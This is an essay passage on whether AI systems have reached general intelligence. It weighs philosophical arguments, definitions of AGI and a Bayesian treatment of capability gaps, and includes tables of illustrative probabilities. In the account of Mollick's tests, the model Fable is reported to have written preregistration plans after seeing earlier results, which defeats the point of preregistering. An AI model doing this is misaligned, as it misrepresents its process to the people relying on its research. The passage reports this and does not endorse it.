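Both were partly right. Anyone who had used the lists to predict which particular sentences language models couldn't handle would have been wrong within two years. But retesting a published list favours the machine, because the list and discussions of it can end up in the training data. Marcus's real prediction was that models would keep failing when a problem was different enough from what they had seen. A fair retest therefore needs new examples of the same kind, such as Ning's private games. In those games, Opus 5 did well with familiar rules but did worse than its predecessor on an unfamiliar combination.

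## The view that a list of gaps is the wrong measure

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about how many of Marcus's examples later models could handle, but both assumed that the count mattered. Other writers think the count doesn't matter, or at least that it can't settle whether a machine is intelligent. The boldest of them believe AI already has general intelligence despite these gaps.

### An argument that AI is already there

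In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence, which informally means the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".
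2. No single person does all of these tasks. A number theorist may know little physics, so we shouldn't require a machine to match the best specialist in every field.
3. We can't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from their behaviour, their conversation and the problems they solve, and no single test is decisive.
4. The same kinds of evidence should count for machines.
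5. LLMs have already provided more of this evidence than we ask of any individual person.
6. Therefore LLMs have general intelligence.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, cites some of the evidence for step 5. In March 2025, judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and readers have preferred some literary texts by LLMs to those of human experts. The article also mentions a survey from the same month in which 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Those researchers may have had a stricter definition of AGI in mind, so their answers and the argument could both be right.

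Step 2 is a good reply to sceptics who collect failures from many specialist fields, since no human could pass a test covering all those fields. It doesn't answer LeCun's examples, because nearly everyone can learn to clear a table.

The word "almost" in step 1 also causes difficulty. It allows a generally intelligent machine some gaps, but the authors don't specify how many. They point out that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it, and that any exact threshold in between would be arbitrary. That is reasonable, but we still have to decide whether the remaining gaps are few and minor enough, which requires something like the sceptics' list.

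### Oracles, bodies and look-up tables

The *Nature* article accepts that LLMs don't set their own goals or act unprompted, but denies that intelligence requires either. It compares an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as giving accurate answers whenever anyone asks. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, thought this far too quick. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent being must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations, and objected that the comparison with the oracle assumes otherwise.

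A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argued that general intelligence requires the ability to decide what is worth doing. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so a system without this ability depends on someone who has it. The general intelligence would then belong to that person, not the tool.

This may be a good reason not to call an oracle intelligent, but it matters less for ability, because we could ask the oracle what is worth doing. If its advice were as good as an experienced scientist's, a simple program could ask for it every morning and pass the answer to another machine. The relevant ability is choosing well when asked, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied seem to have been weak at it. Another commenter on Leiter Reports added that the lack of independent goals is partly a commercial decision.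 Companies want predictable products, and researchers have already built experimental agents that generate their own goals.

The authors' answer to the objection that AI lacks a body is weaker. They call the demand for a body "an anthropocentric bias", because we would consider a bodiless alien intelligent if it spoke to us by radio. Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that the authors had themselves defined general intelligence by human tasks. The alien might be brilliant and still not meet their definition, since controlling one's movements is among the things human minds do. They could limit the definition to tasks that need no body, but they would need a reason other than that machines do badly at the rest.

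They also note that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking was never disembodied, as Conner pointed out. He had full use of his body throughout childhood, so he had the early physical experience that LeCun thinks LLMs lack.

Children need far fewer examples than LLMs do, and the authors have a better answer to this. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess because the learning is over before the game begins. But much of a new employee's work is learning how things are done in that office, and someone who takes ten times as long to learn is worse at the job. Slow learning is therefore itself a gap whenever learning is part of the task.

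The authors excuse LLMs' confident false statements by pointing out that people have false memories too. A commenter on Daily Nous replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is weak, whereas nobody can predict an LLM's mistakes. Researchers could test this by asking professors and models how likely each of their answers is to be right, then comparing those probabilities with how often the answers are right. Models from early 2025 did badly at this on Humanity's Last Exam, but that result is too old to show how well current models would do.

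The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who commented on both blogs, has a more basic objection. He imagines a table that lists every possible typed conversation with a sensible reply to each. A machine that only looked up the replies would behave perfectly, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He argues that when we credit a stranger with intelligence, we rely on both the stranger's behaviour and our knowledge that the stranger is a human using a normal brain. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is usually enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if shoppers know that people have been making convincing fakes.

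No one could build such a table. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters, or about 10¹⁴³¹, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because he is making a point about the concept of intelligence. He is right that the table refutes any definition of intelligence as good behaviour. But behaviour serves only as evidence in steps 3 and 4, and there the size matters. A real machine that converses well on any subject can't have stored every reply, so it must have a more compact way of producing them.

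Maudlin also claims that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His comparison with fruit is more useful, because knowing how a thing was made helps us predict what it will do in untested conditions. That applies to ability as much as to intelligence.

Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the other blog, described a gap that more training text might never close. LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He believes that judges sometimes decide on political or social grounds that they leave out of their written opinions, so those opinions don't give a model trained on them the real reasons. A commenter asked whether this made the models unintelligent or just ignorant. The question is fair because a brilliant person who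 had read only published judgments would make the same mistakes.

The same commenter thought "intelligence" had no single coherent definition, and compared it to "game", Wittgenstein's example of a word that people use easily but can't define. If aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, we could argue endlessly about whether that was a game, but it would be more useful to create a new category for what they were doing.

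### Ability without a single scale

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, propose such a category in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject the usual view that AI climbs a single scale from narrow programs through the human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. There are countless kinds of each, and a system can be very good with some and hopeless with others, so its intelligence can't be reduced to one number without arbitrary choices.

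Suppose that a machine scores 100 for mathematics and 20 for housework, while a person scores 30 and 90. If the two skills count equally, the machine and the person both average 60. The machine wins by 68 to 54 if mathematics counts for 60% of the total, but the person wins by 66 to 52 if housework does. No fact about the machine or the person determines which weights to use.

The ranking doesn't depend on the weights when one side is better at every task, but this becomes rare as the number of tasks grows. If two systems each had an even chance of being ahead at each of ten unrelated tasks, one of them would lead at all ten in only one comparison out of 512. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so it makes some sense to call one person cleverer than another. Researchers can measure whether the same is true of machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale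 loses a lot of information only to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak.

They expect AI to remain strange because its structure, goals and history differ so much from ours. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who points out that chatbots already surpass us in some ways and fall short in others. Engineers would have to make a chatbot worse at many things for it to match a normal person's abilities exactly. A machine could therefore become far more capable than we are overall without its abilities ever resembling ours.

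Chilson and Schwitzgebel also discuss pictures that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make image-recognition programs commit absurd mistakes. Critics have taken these mistakes as proof that the programs never learned what the objects were. In 2019, however, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

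That comparison is fair if the machine can work around its blind spots as people do. Someone who suspects that two lines only look unequal can measure them. KataGo had no comparable way to check its judgment, and new versions of the same attack kept beating it even after extra training.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, Chollet's test for AGI may be much too strict. People might keep finding tasks that are easy for them and hard for machines even after machines had surpassed them at nearly all paid work. Sceptics could then be right about every gap they named and still badly underestimate AI. But lists of gaps would still count against claims of superintelligence such as Musk's, whatever weights one preferred.

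### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, described one of these uneven profiles in November 2026, when he asked on his blog, One Useful Thing, whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was AGI. He used AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he acknowledges, most actual jobs. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI".

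Some of the results that impressed him were in programming. He asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for this, but Fable worked out how to control the lights and wrote six playable games, all on the first attempt.

Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issue. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before taking customers' money, so the test didn't show whether Fable could run the business. Fable estimated the chance of success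 at 20% to 40%.

Fable's weaknesses were mostly in taste and judgment. Mollick asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first attempt was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. When he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm mattered, it gave confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden had said about the poem. Mollick had to point out each problem, which Fable then fixed within minutes.

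A research project went wrong in a similar way. Fable chose a good question: whether lower fees lead people to register more companies. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. But the paper was 182 pages, because Fable responded to every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also told it to preregister the study, which means putting the plan on public record before analysing the data. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some after seeing earlier results.

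These are one user's impressions, and he didn't give the same instructions to human experts. He is unsure whether some of the failures were due to Fable's taste or his own vague requests. No human has fully checked the research paper. Still, the tasks were closer to real work than most benchmarks, and they were varied enough that Anthropic probably hadn't trained Fable for all of them.

Mollick had already used the label "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 for o3 and Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He meant that the models were superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them. By late 2026 he thought the unevenness was no longer about simple errors. The label therefore covers models of very different ability, and his descriptions of what went wrong are more informative.

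One weakness can also matter more in practice than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument might suggest. Mollick (2025) explains in *The Shape of AI* that a very capable system can't automate a whole workflow if it fails at a single critical step. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a system succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 20% of the time at the other. Its average success rate is 91%, but it will complete the whole job only about 18% of the time. An employer should therefore pay most attention to the worst step, even if performance on that step is weak evidence of how general the system's intelligence is.

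### The human of the gaps

The writer L. M. Sacasas has an objection to lists of gaps that doesn't depend on how well machines perform. In a passage that Walbert quotes, he criticises people who look for the essence of the human being in whatever physical, intellectual or creative things machines can't yet do. He calls this the "human of the gaps" and thinks it is as misguided as looking for God in the gaps of science.

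Like Drummond and Coulson's second objection, this one would hold even if no gap ever closed. If robots never learned to clear a dinner table, it wouldn't follow that clearing tables is what makes us human. A baby can't clear a table either, and is no less human for it. The same is true of playing chess and writing poetry. If an ability isn't what makes us human, people lose nothing essential when a machine acquires it.

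Sacasas's argument weakens the motive that Tesler saw behind the AI effect, because people who don't define humanity by its intelligence have less reason to deny that a machine is intelligent. It doesn't help us predict whether machines will reach the human level, and it doesn't apply to people who list gaps for other purposes. LeCun, for example, mentions dishwashers because he wants to find out what kind of system to build, and he doesn't need a theory of what makes us human to do that.

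### How the definition decides the verdict

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026). He repeated the claim in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era. When one of them asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, as Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports.

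AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. It compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the years, and notes that none of them is generally accepted. The table below combines part of that comparison with two other sources. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* applies the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports how Astra does on ten tasks listed by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

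| Standard | What a system has to do | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Converse like a person | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | Results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows |
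| Marcus and Brundage's list | Complete at least eight of ten tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate |

Selmer Bringsjord, who preferred creativity to chess as a test after Deep Blue's victory, helped invent the Lovelace Test. Its flaw is that an LLM may pass partly because its designers understand it poorly, since nobody can trace in detail how an LLM composes a story. If they later learned to explain the process, the same model could fail without having changed. Minsky complained about people who find creativity only in what nobody can explain, and the test comes close to using that mistake as its criterion.

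Marcus and Brundage's list is demanding in a different way. One of the tasks is to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and hardly any person could complete eight of the ten. They proposed that completing eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, which is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that failing is strong evidence against it, since most people have general intelligence and would fail.

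Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop another definition of AGI and then judged Astra by the ten tasks. Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. But Marcus and Brundage published them at the end of 2024, long before Astra existed, so Marcus didn't invent them to deny that Astra is AGI.

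In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many colleagues proposed the other definition of AGI, as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used psychologists' research on human abilities to divide this into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

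The equal weights are the kind of choice that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary. A system could score 90% without being able to remember anything new from one day to the next, which would rule it out for most jobs. The domains come from studies of how abilities vary among people, and machines' abilities may divide up differently. The separate domain scores are more useful than the total because they identify particular weaknesses that researchers can work on and retest.

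A verdict can also depend on what counts as a single system. Soon after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what a different model did. This restriction should also apply to the argument in *Nature*, which excuses machines from mastering every field because no individual person does. It would be unfair to combine the achievements of several machines and compare them with one person.

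The result also depends on the success rate required. Huxiu cites a measurement in which AI could complete 12-hour tasks unaided if it had to succeed only half the time, but only 70-minute tasks if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Huxiu also argues that AGI can't have arrived, because people would have stopped arguing about it if it had. The disagreement shows only that no system has yet satisfied everyone's definition. Astra could meet several looser definitions while people who prefer stricter ones continued to object.

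The term "AGI" was loosely defined from the start. According to Huxiu, a group of researchers needed a title for a book in the early 2000s, when people were already using "AI" for chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested adding "general". The group wanted to distinguish machines with broad abilities from programs that did only one thing. Today's LLMs clearly have broad abilities, but that doesn't mean they can do everything people do. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, thinks the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test".

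Many current definitions restrict AGI to cognitive tasks, so LLMs don't have to do physical tasks such as housework to qualify. Melanie Mitchell doubts that we can separate cognitive from physical intelligence so cleanly. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, she called the idea that intelligence is all in the brain a common fallacy in AI research, because human thought seems to depend heavily on perception, action and emotion.

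If Mitchell is right about machines as well as people, systems without bodies should keep failing at some tasks that look purely intellectual. The Riemann proof is evidence against this in mathematics. Mollick's Auden website is a more promising example, since Fable didn't identify its first version as boring, and it may be hard to judge what will bore people without ever having been bored. But companies could train a model on readers' reactions to thousands of websites. If that taught it to avoid making dull websites on unfamiliar subjects, lacking a body would have had little to do with this gap.

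## How much a gap counts as evidence

Suppose that a company did train a model on readers' reactions until its websites stopped being dull. An optimist would say that another gap had closed, and a sceptic would say that the company had covered up the fault. Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising probabilities, lets us work out how far such a result should move either of them. In terms of odds, the rule is

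odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 75% to odds of 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

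Let H be the hypothesis that present methods, extended far enough, can produce AI that does as well as an ordinary adult across the range of intellectual tasks. H is the opposite of the wrong-method claim. Suppose someone gives H a probability of 50%. Nobody has measured the other probabilities below, so they are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

### One gap, open or closed

If H is false, today's systems are certain to have a gap somewhere. If H is true, they probably still have one, because engineers haven't finished the work. If that probability is 0.95, the likelihood ratio is also 0.95, and the probability of H falls from 50% to about 49%. A gap by itself is therefore very weak evidence for the wrong-method claim, even when the gap is real.

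A gap that has outlasted ten years of heavy effort is much better evidence. It might have a 0.3 chance of lasting that long if H is true and 0.9 if H is false. That likelihood ratio of one third lowers the probability of H from 50% to 25%.

Now suppose sceptics said present methods could never close this gap, and present methods closed it within the ten years. Since the gap had to either close or stay open, the probability of its closing was 0.7 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. The ratio is 7, which raises the probability of H from 50% to 87.5%. Sceptics who would have treated the gap's survival as strong evidence have to accept that its closing is strong evidence against them. Nobody can design a test that is bound to support their own side, because the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting probability. Here the gap had a 40% chance of closing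 and a 60% chance of staying open, and 0.4 × 87.5% + 0.6 × 25% = 50%.

Training aimed at the task makes the test less informative. If a company could probably have closed the gap that way even with H false, the probability of closing it might be 0.7 if H is true and 0.5 if H is false. Success would then raise the probability of H only to 58%, and failure would lower it to 37.5% instead of 25%.

The table repeats these calculations for people who start out with different opinions.

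| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | H from 10% | H from 50% | H from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare gap | 0.95 | 9.5% | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| A gap that outlasts ten years of heavy effort | 0.33 | 3.6% | 25% | 75% |
| The closing of a gap said to be uncloseable | 7 | 43.8% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| The same, if targeted training could have closed it anyway | 1.4 | 13.5% | 58.3% | 92.6% |

Someone who began at 10% would still think H more likely false than true after the most dramatic closing of a gap in the table, and someone who began at 90% would still be at 75% after ten years of failure. Neither is being stubborn, but each needs a reason for the starting point. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson regrets how he chose his starting point. In 2009 he said that, for all he knew, AI surpassing humans might be thousands of years away, and he thought this was an admission of ignorance. He later decided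 he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, and had in practice assumed that things would stay much the same.

A long list of gaps adds less evidence than it seems to, because the gaps aren't independent. Once we know that engineers haven't finished, we should expect many gaps whether or not H is true, so the tenth adds very little. If ten bare gaps were independent, they would multiply the odds of H by 0.95 ten times and lower its probability from 50% to 37%, but because they overlap, the actual drop should be smaller.

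The balance between the two outcomes can also help reveal inconsistencies. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay in which Pinker doubts that larger versions of GPT-3 would avoid its silly mistakes. He thought that enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model, and that even if the mistakes disappeared, this would not show that the models were approaching AGI. If he meant only that it wouldn't prove it, he was right. But if he meant that it would be no evidence at all, then the mistakes were no evidence against it either. Pinker could accept that, because he considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He was also using the mistakes as evidence on a different question, whether people produce language the way GPT-3 does, and they are relevant to that.

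### Counting closed gaps

The gap-closing reply has a formula of its own, Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that every gap has the same chance of closing within some period, say ten years, and that we know nothing about this chance, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the chance is *p*, then *n* gaps all close with probability *p*ⁿ. The average of *p*ⁿ over all the possible values is 1/(*n* + 1). The average for *n* + *m* gaps is likewise 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability that the next *m* gaps will all close, once *n* have closed and none has failed to:

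P(next *m* all close) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

For a single gap, this probability is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 gaps have closed, the next one has a 95% chance of closing, but the chance that the next ten all close is 68%, and for the next hundred it is 17%. The probability approaches zero as *m* grows, so on these assumptions no finite record could make it likely that an unlimited series of gaps will all close.

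An optimist can fairly object that this result comes from the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that every gap is certain to close. If we give that possibility 10% at the start and spread the other 90% evenly as before, 20 closings raise it to 70%. So the record can support the claim that all gaps will close if we already took that claim seriously.

The phrase "and none has failed to" is a more serious problem, because a list of closed gaps can't include any failures. A fair count would also include the gaps that people had named by the start of the period and that were still open at the end. With 20 closed and 5 still open, the chance that the next gap will close falls to 78%, and the chance that the next ten all will, as the optimist argues, falls from 68% to 12%.

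The formula also assumes that we have no reason to expect the next gap to differ from those before it. This fails if the easy gaps close first. If 20 of 30 gaps each have a 99% chance of closing and the other 10 each have a 30% chance, the first 20 to close will probably be the easy ones. The formula would then give the remaining 10 a 68% chance of all closing, when the true figure is about 1 in 170,000. Moravec's flood has the same problem, because water reaches the low ground first. The number of hills already under water is therefore a poor guide to whether the peaks will flood, and optimists who like his image should argue instead from how fast the water is rising and why.

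Sceptics can misuse this point by calling a gap easy only after it has closed. They need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the outcome. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives an example from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which people with a proven record of successful prediction put the chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. They clearly considered this gap hard, and it closed on time. That result favours a forecast of even odds over theirs by a factor of about 22. This is one question from a tournament, and Williams chose it to illustrate how critics of AI have been wrong, but the forecasters recorded their estimate in advance.

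One can also use the same formula to argue against human-level AI, by counting years without success instead of closed gaps. Tom Davidson tried this in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that his model treats each calendar year as an attempt to build AGI with a constant but unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, starting in 1956, Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2036.

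Davidson rejected that answer because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high. He preferred a much lower starting chance, such as 1 in 300. With that start and his preferred way of updating, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 comes to 4%. His central estimate, which combined several versions of the model, was 8%. The forecast is therefore low mostly because of the assumption that AGI was always going to be hard, and only slightly because of the long wait. The model also leaves out everything except the yearly absence of AGI and the resources spent on it, so it isn't a current forecast.

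### How gaps get onto the list

Benchmark developers want tests that current models fail, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. A developer who discards every task that models can already do will find a gap whether H is true or false. That gap has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so it is even less informative than a bare one. People who cite the low first scores on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence against present methods have to allow for this. How long the scores stayed low is better evidence, because the developers couldn't choose that.

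In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have responded to plateaus on old benchmarks by introducing new ones. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. These are not necessarily 29 closed gaps, because they call a benchmark saturated when the scores of the top five models are too close together to rank reliably, and models can bunch together at a low score as well as a high one. The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on how much weight large test sets get. When they counted test size in full, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category, out of five.

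Their sample illustrates selection on the optimists' side as well. It includes only text-based tests with a clear scoring method and up-to-date results for several models. This was sensible for their purpose, but the sample can't show whether robots are getting better at housework. The gaps that people remember as closed, such as chess, Go and the Mathematical Olympiad, also come mostly from tasks that a computer can attempt on its own and that have checkable answers. Closing twenty such gaps would be good evidence that AI will manage the next checkable task, but much weaker evidence that it will be able to run a kitchen.

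*Infinite midwit* makes a stronger claim. The essay separates problems with verifiable solutions from vague ones, such as how to live a good life, and argues that AI has a "hole" in its abilities for the second kind that is as big as it was in 2022. It places good writing partly in this hole. The essay may be right, but the lack of agreed answers makes its claim hard to check, just as it makes these abilities hard to train. The essay goes too far when it also claims that nobody can train them at all, because a company could use readers' preferences about prose as training data even though readers disagree.

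### What makes a gap informative

A gap is informative when it is much more likely to persist, or to close, under one hypothesis than under the other. A few features make a gap more likely to be informative.

Sceptics should name the gap before they see the results. Suppose that a system succeeds 99% of the time at each of 500 unrelated tasks. The chance that it fails at least one of them is over 99%, so a critic who can search all 500 will nearly always find a failure. If the critic had named one task beforehand, the chance of failure would have been only 1%, and a failure would have been surprising. Marcus and Alexander did better than most people by betting on what AI would be able to do by 2030. Aaronson noticed that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric did.

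A gap is also more useful if the sceptic gives a cause for it, because a cause predicts other failures. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a method that estimates a system's abilities from its successes and failures and the demands of each task, then uses those estimates to predict the result of a new task. Suppose a system does well at short jobs in both familiar and unfamiliar offices, but fails at a long job in a familiar one. Trouble with long jobs explains this better than trouble with unfamiliar places, so we should expect it to fail at the next long job too. Now suppose a sceptic's theory leads to two independent predictions of this kind, each with a probability of 0.5 if H is true and 0.9 if H is false. If both come true, the probability of H falls from 50% to about 24%, roughly as far as it fell after ten years of failure.

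The stated cause of a gap can also turn out to be wrong. In 2022 Pinker observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could bluff. He said this was because the program wasn't set up to take in or express intentions. Within a year people were using chatbots for all three tasks, though sometimes unwisely. Pinker could reply that extra training to follow instructions had supplied what was missing. But then engineers had supplied it without the deep rethinking of how to represent intentions that he had thought necessary.

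If hardly anyone works on a gap for ten years, its survival is weak evidence against H, because it would probably survive whether or not H is true. If the chance of survival is 0.85 when H is true and 0.95 when H is false, the gap's survival lowers the probability of H only to 47%. Calendar years are thus a poor measure of how hard people have tried. When Davidson counted attempts by the amount of computing used to develop AI instead of by years, his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. The estimate rose because he expected computing to grow quickly, so the years ahead would contain many more attempts.

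Finally, a closed gap counts as evidence only if we can rule out that the model was trained on the test. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, collect evidence that this is a common problem. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess what it was. That is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting whether test questions leaked into training data works reliably in all conditions. They reasonably infer that a leak can rarely be ruled out, but they also treat leaks as the general explanation for high scores, which their evidence doesn't support.

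*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 paper, makes an equally sweeping claim that benchmarks have no value for inferring the cause of a correct answer, since a test can't show whether the test taker knew the answers or just the answer key. But Bayes' rule is a method for inferring causes from effects. By that rule, a correct answer is evidence of ability to the extent that it would be less likely under the other explanations. Correct answers to new questions make it very unlikely that the test taker knew only the key.

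A comment under *On being wrong about AI* proposes a good test that has only some of these features. In December 2023 a reader, Mark Srednicki, wrote that he saw no sign that human-level AI was close. His benchmark was for a mathematical AI to find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone. He committed to this benchmark in advance, and the result would be easy to check. But mathematicians published that proof in 1949, so a model trained on their work might only be reproducing it. To run the test properly, someone would have to train a model without the proof or anything derived from it. An original proof of an unsolved problem avoids this difficulty.

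### The three conclusions

The not-yet claim is much easier to support than the wrong-method claim. One real gap is enough, whether or not sceptics named it in advance or can explain it. But they do have to show that the gap is real. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that it is particularly hard to be sure that an AI system lacks an ability, because its performance depends on how people instruct it and on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same games are an example. A sceptic should therefore try several reasonable set-ups before calling a failure a gap.

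The features of a gap matter a great deal for the wrong-method claim. LeCun's example of clearing a dinner table after one demonstration has most of the relevant features, but the gap hasn't lasted long enough yet. If robots still can't do it in 2034 after a decade of heavy effort, H should fall substantially, at least if we count the task as partly intellectual. One of the most informative gap closings so far counts against LeCun, since he had named mathematics in advance as something LLMs are not good for, and an LLM then helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The likelihood ratio gets closer to 1 the more of the credit belongs to the proof checker or the mathematician.

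The never claim gets almost nothing from gaps. To see why, divide the alternatives to H in two. Give H 50% as before, give 40% to the view that only some other method can reach the human level, and give 10% to the never claim. A gap that outlasts ten years of work with present methods has a probability of 0.3 under H and 0.9 under each of the others:

| | Before | After the gap survives | After the gap closes |
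|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods can reach the human level (H) | 50% | 25% | 87.5% |
| Only another method can | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| No machine can | 10% | 15% | 2.5% |

The probability of the never claim rises from 10% to 15%, but only because H has become less likely. The view that another method is needed remains exactly four times as likely as the never claim, whether the gap survives or closes, because both views predict the same results for present methods. A failure of today's systems therefore doesn't help us tell whether human-level AI is impossible or needs a method that nobody has invented yet.

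Some people are completely certain of the never claim, and evidence can't change their view, since odds of zero multiplied by any ratio are still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Someone who believes that human-level AI is logically or mathematically impossible can follow this rule and still claim certainty, but only with a proof. Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible based on an argument about which systems mathematics can model, not on a list of tasks that machines fail.

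## Proofs offered that human-level AI is impossible

A sceptic who could prove that human-level AI is impossible wouldn't need to point to gaps in what machines can do. Anyone who knows Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number can reject every candidate without checking it. Similarly, if logic or mathematics ruled out human-level AI, it wouldn't matter how many benchmarks machines had passed or how quickly. With such a proof, the sceptic could also be certain that AI will never reach human level without breaking Cromwell's rule.

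However, a theorem in this area concerns a mathematical model of machines and people, so someone has to show that real machines and people fit the model. Readers can also test such a proof by applying its reasoning to people, who acquire much of their ability by learning. If the reasoning would show that people can't do what they do, the proof either contains a mistake or establishes less than it seems to.

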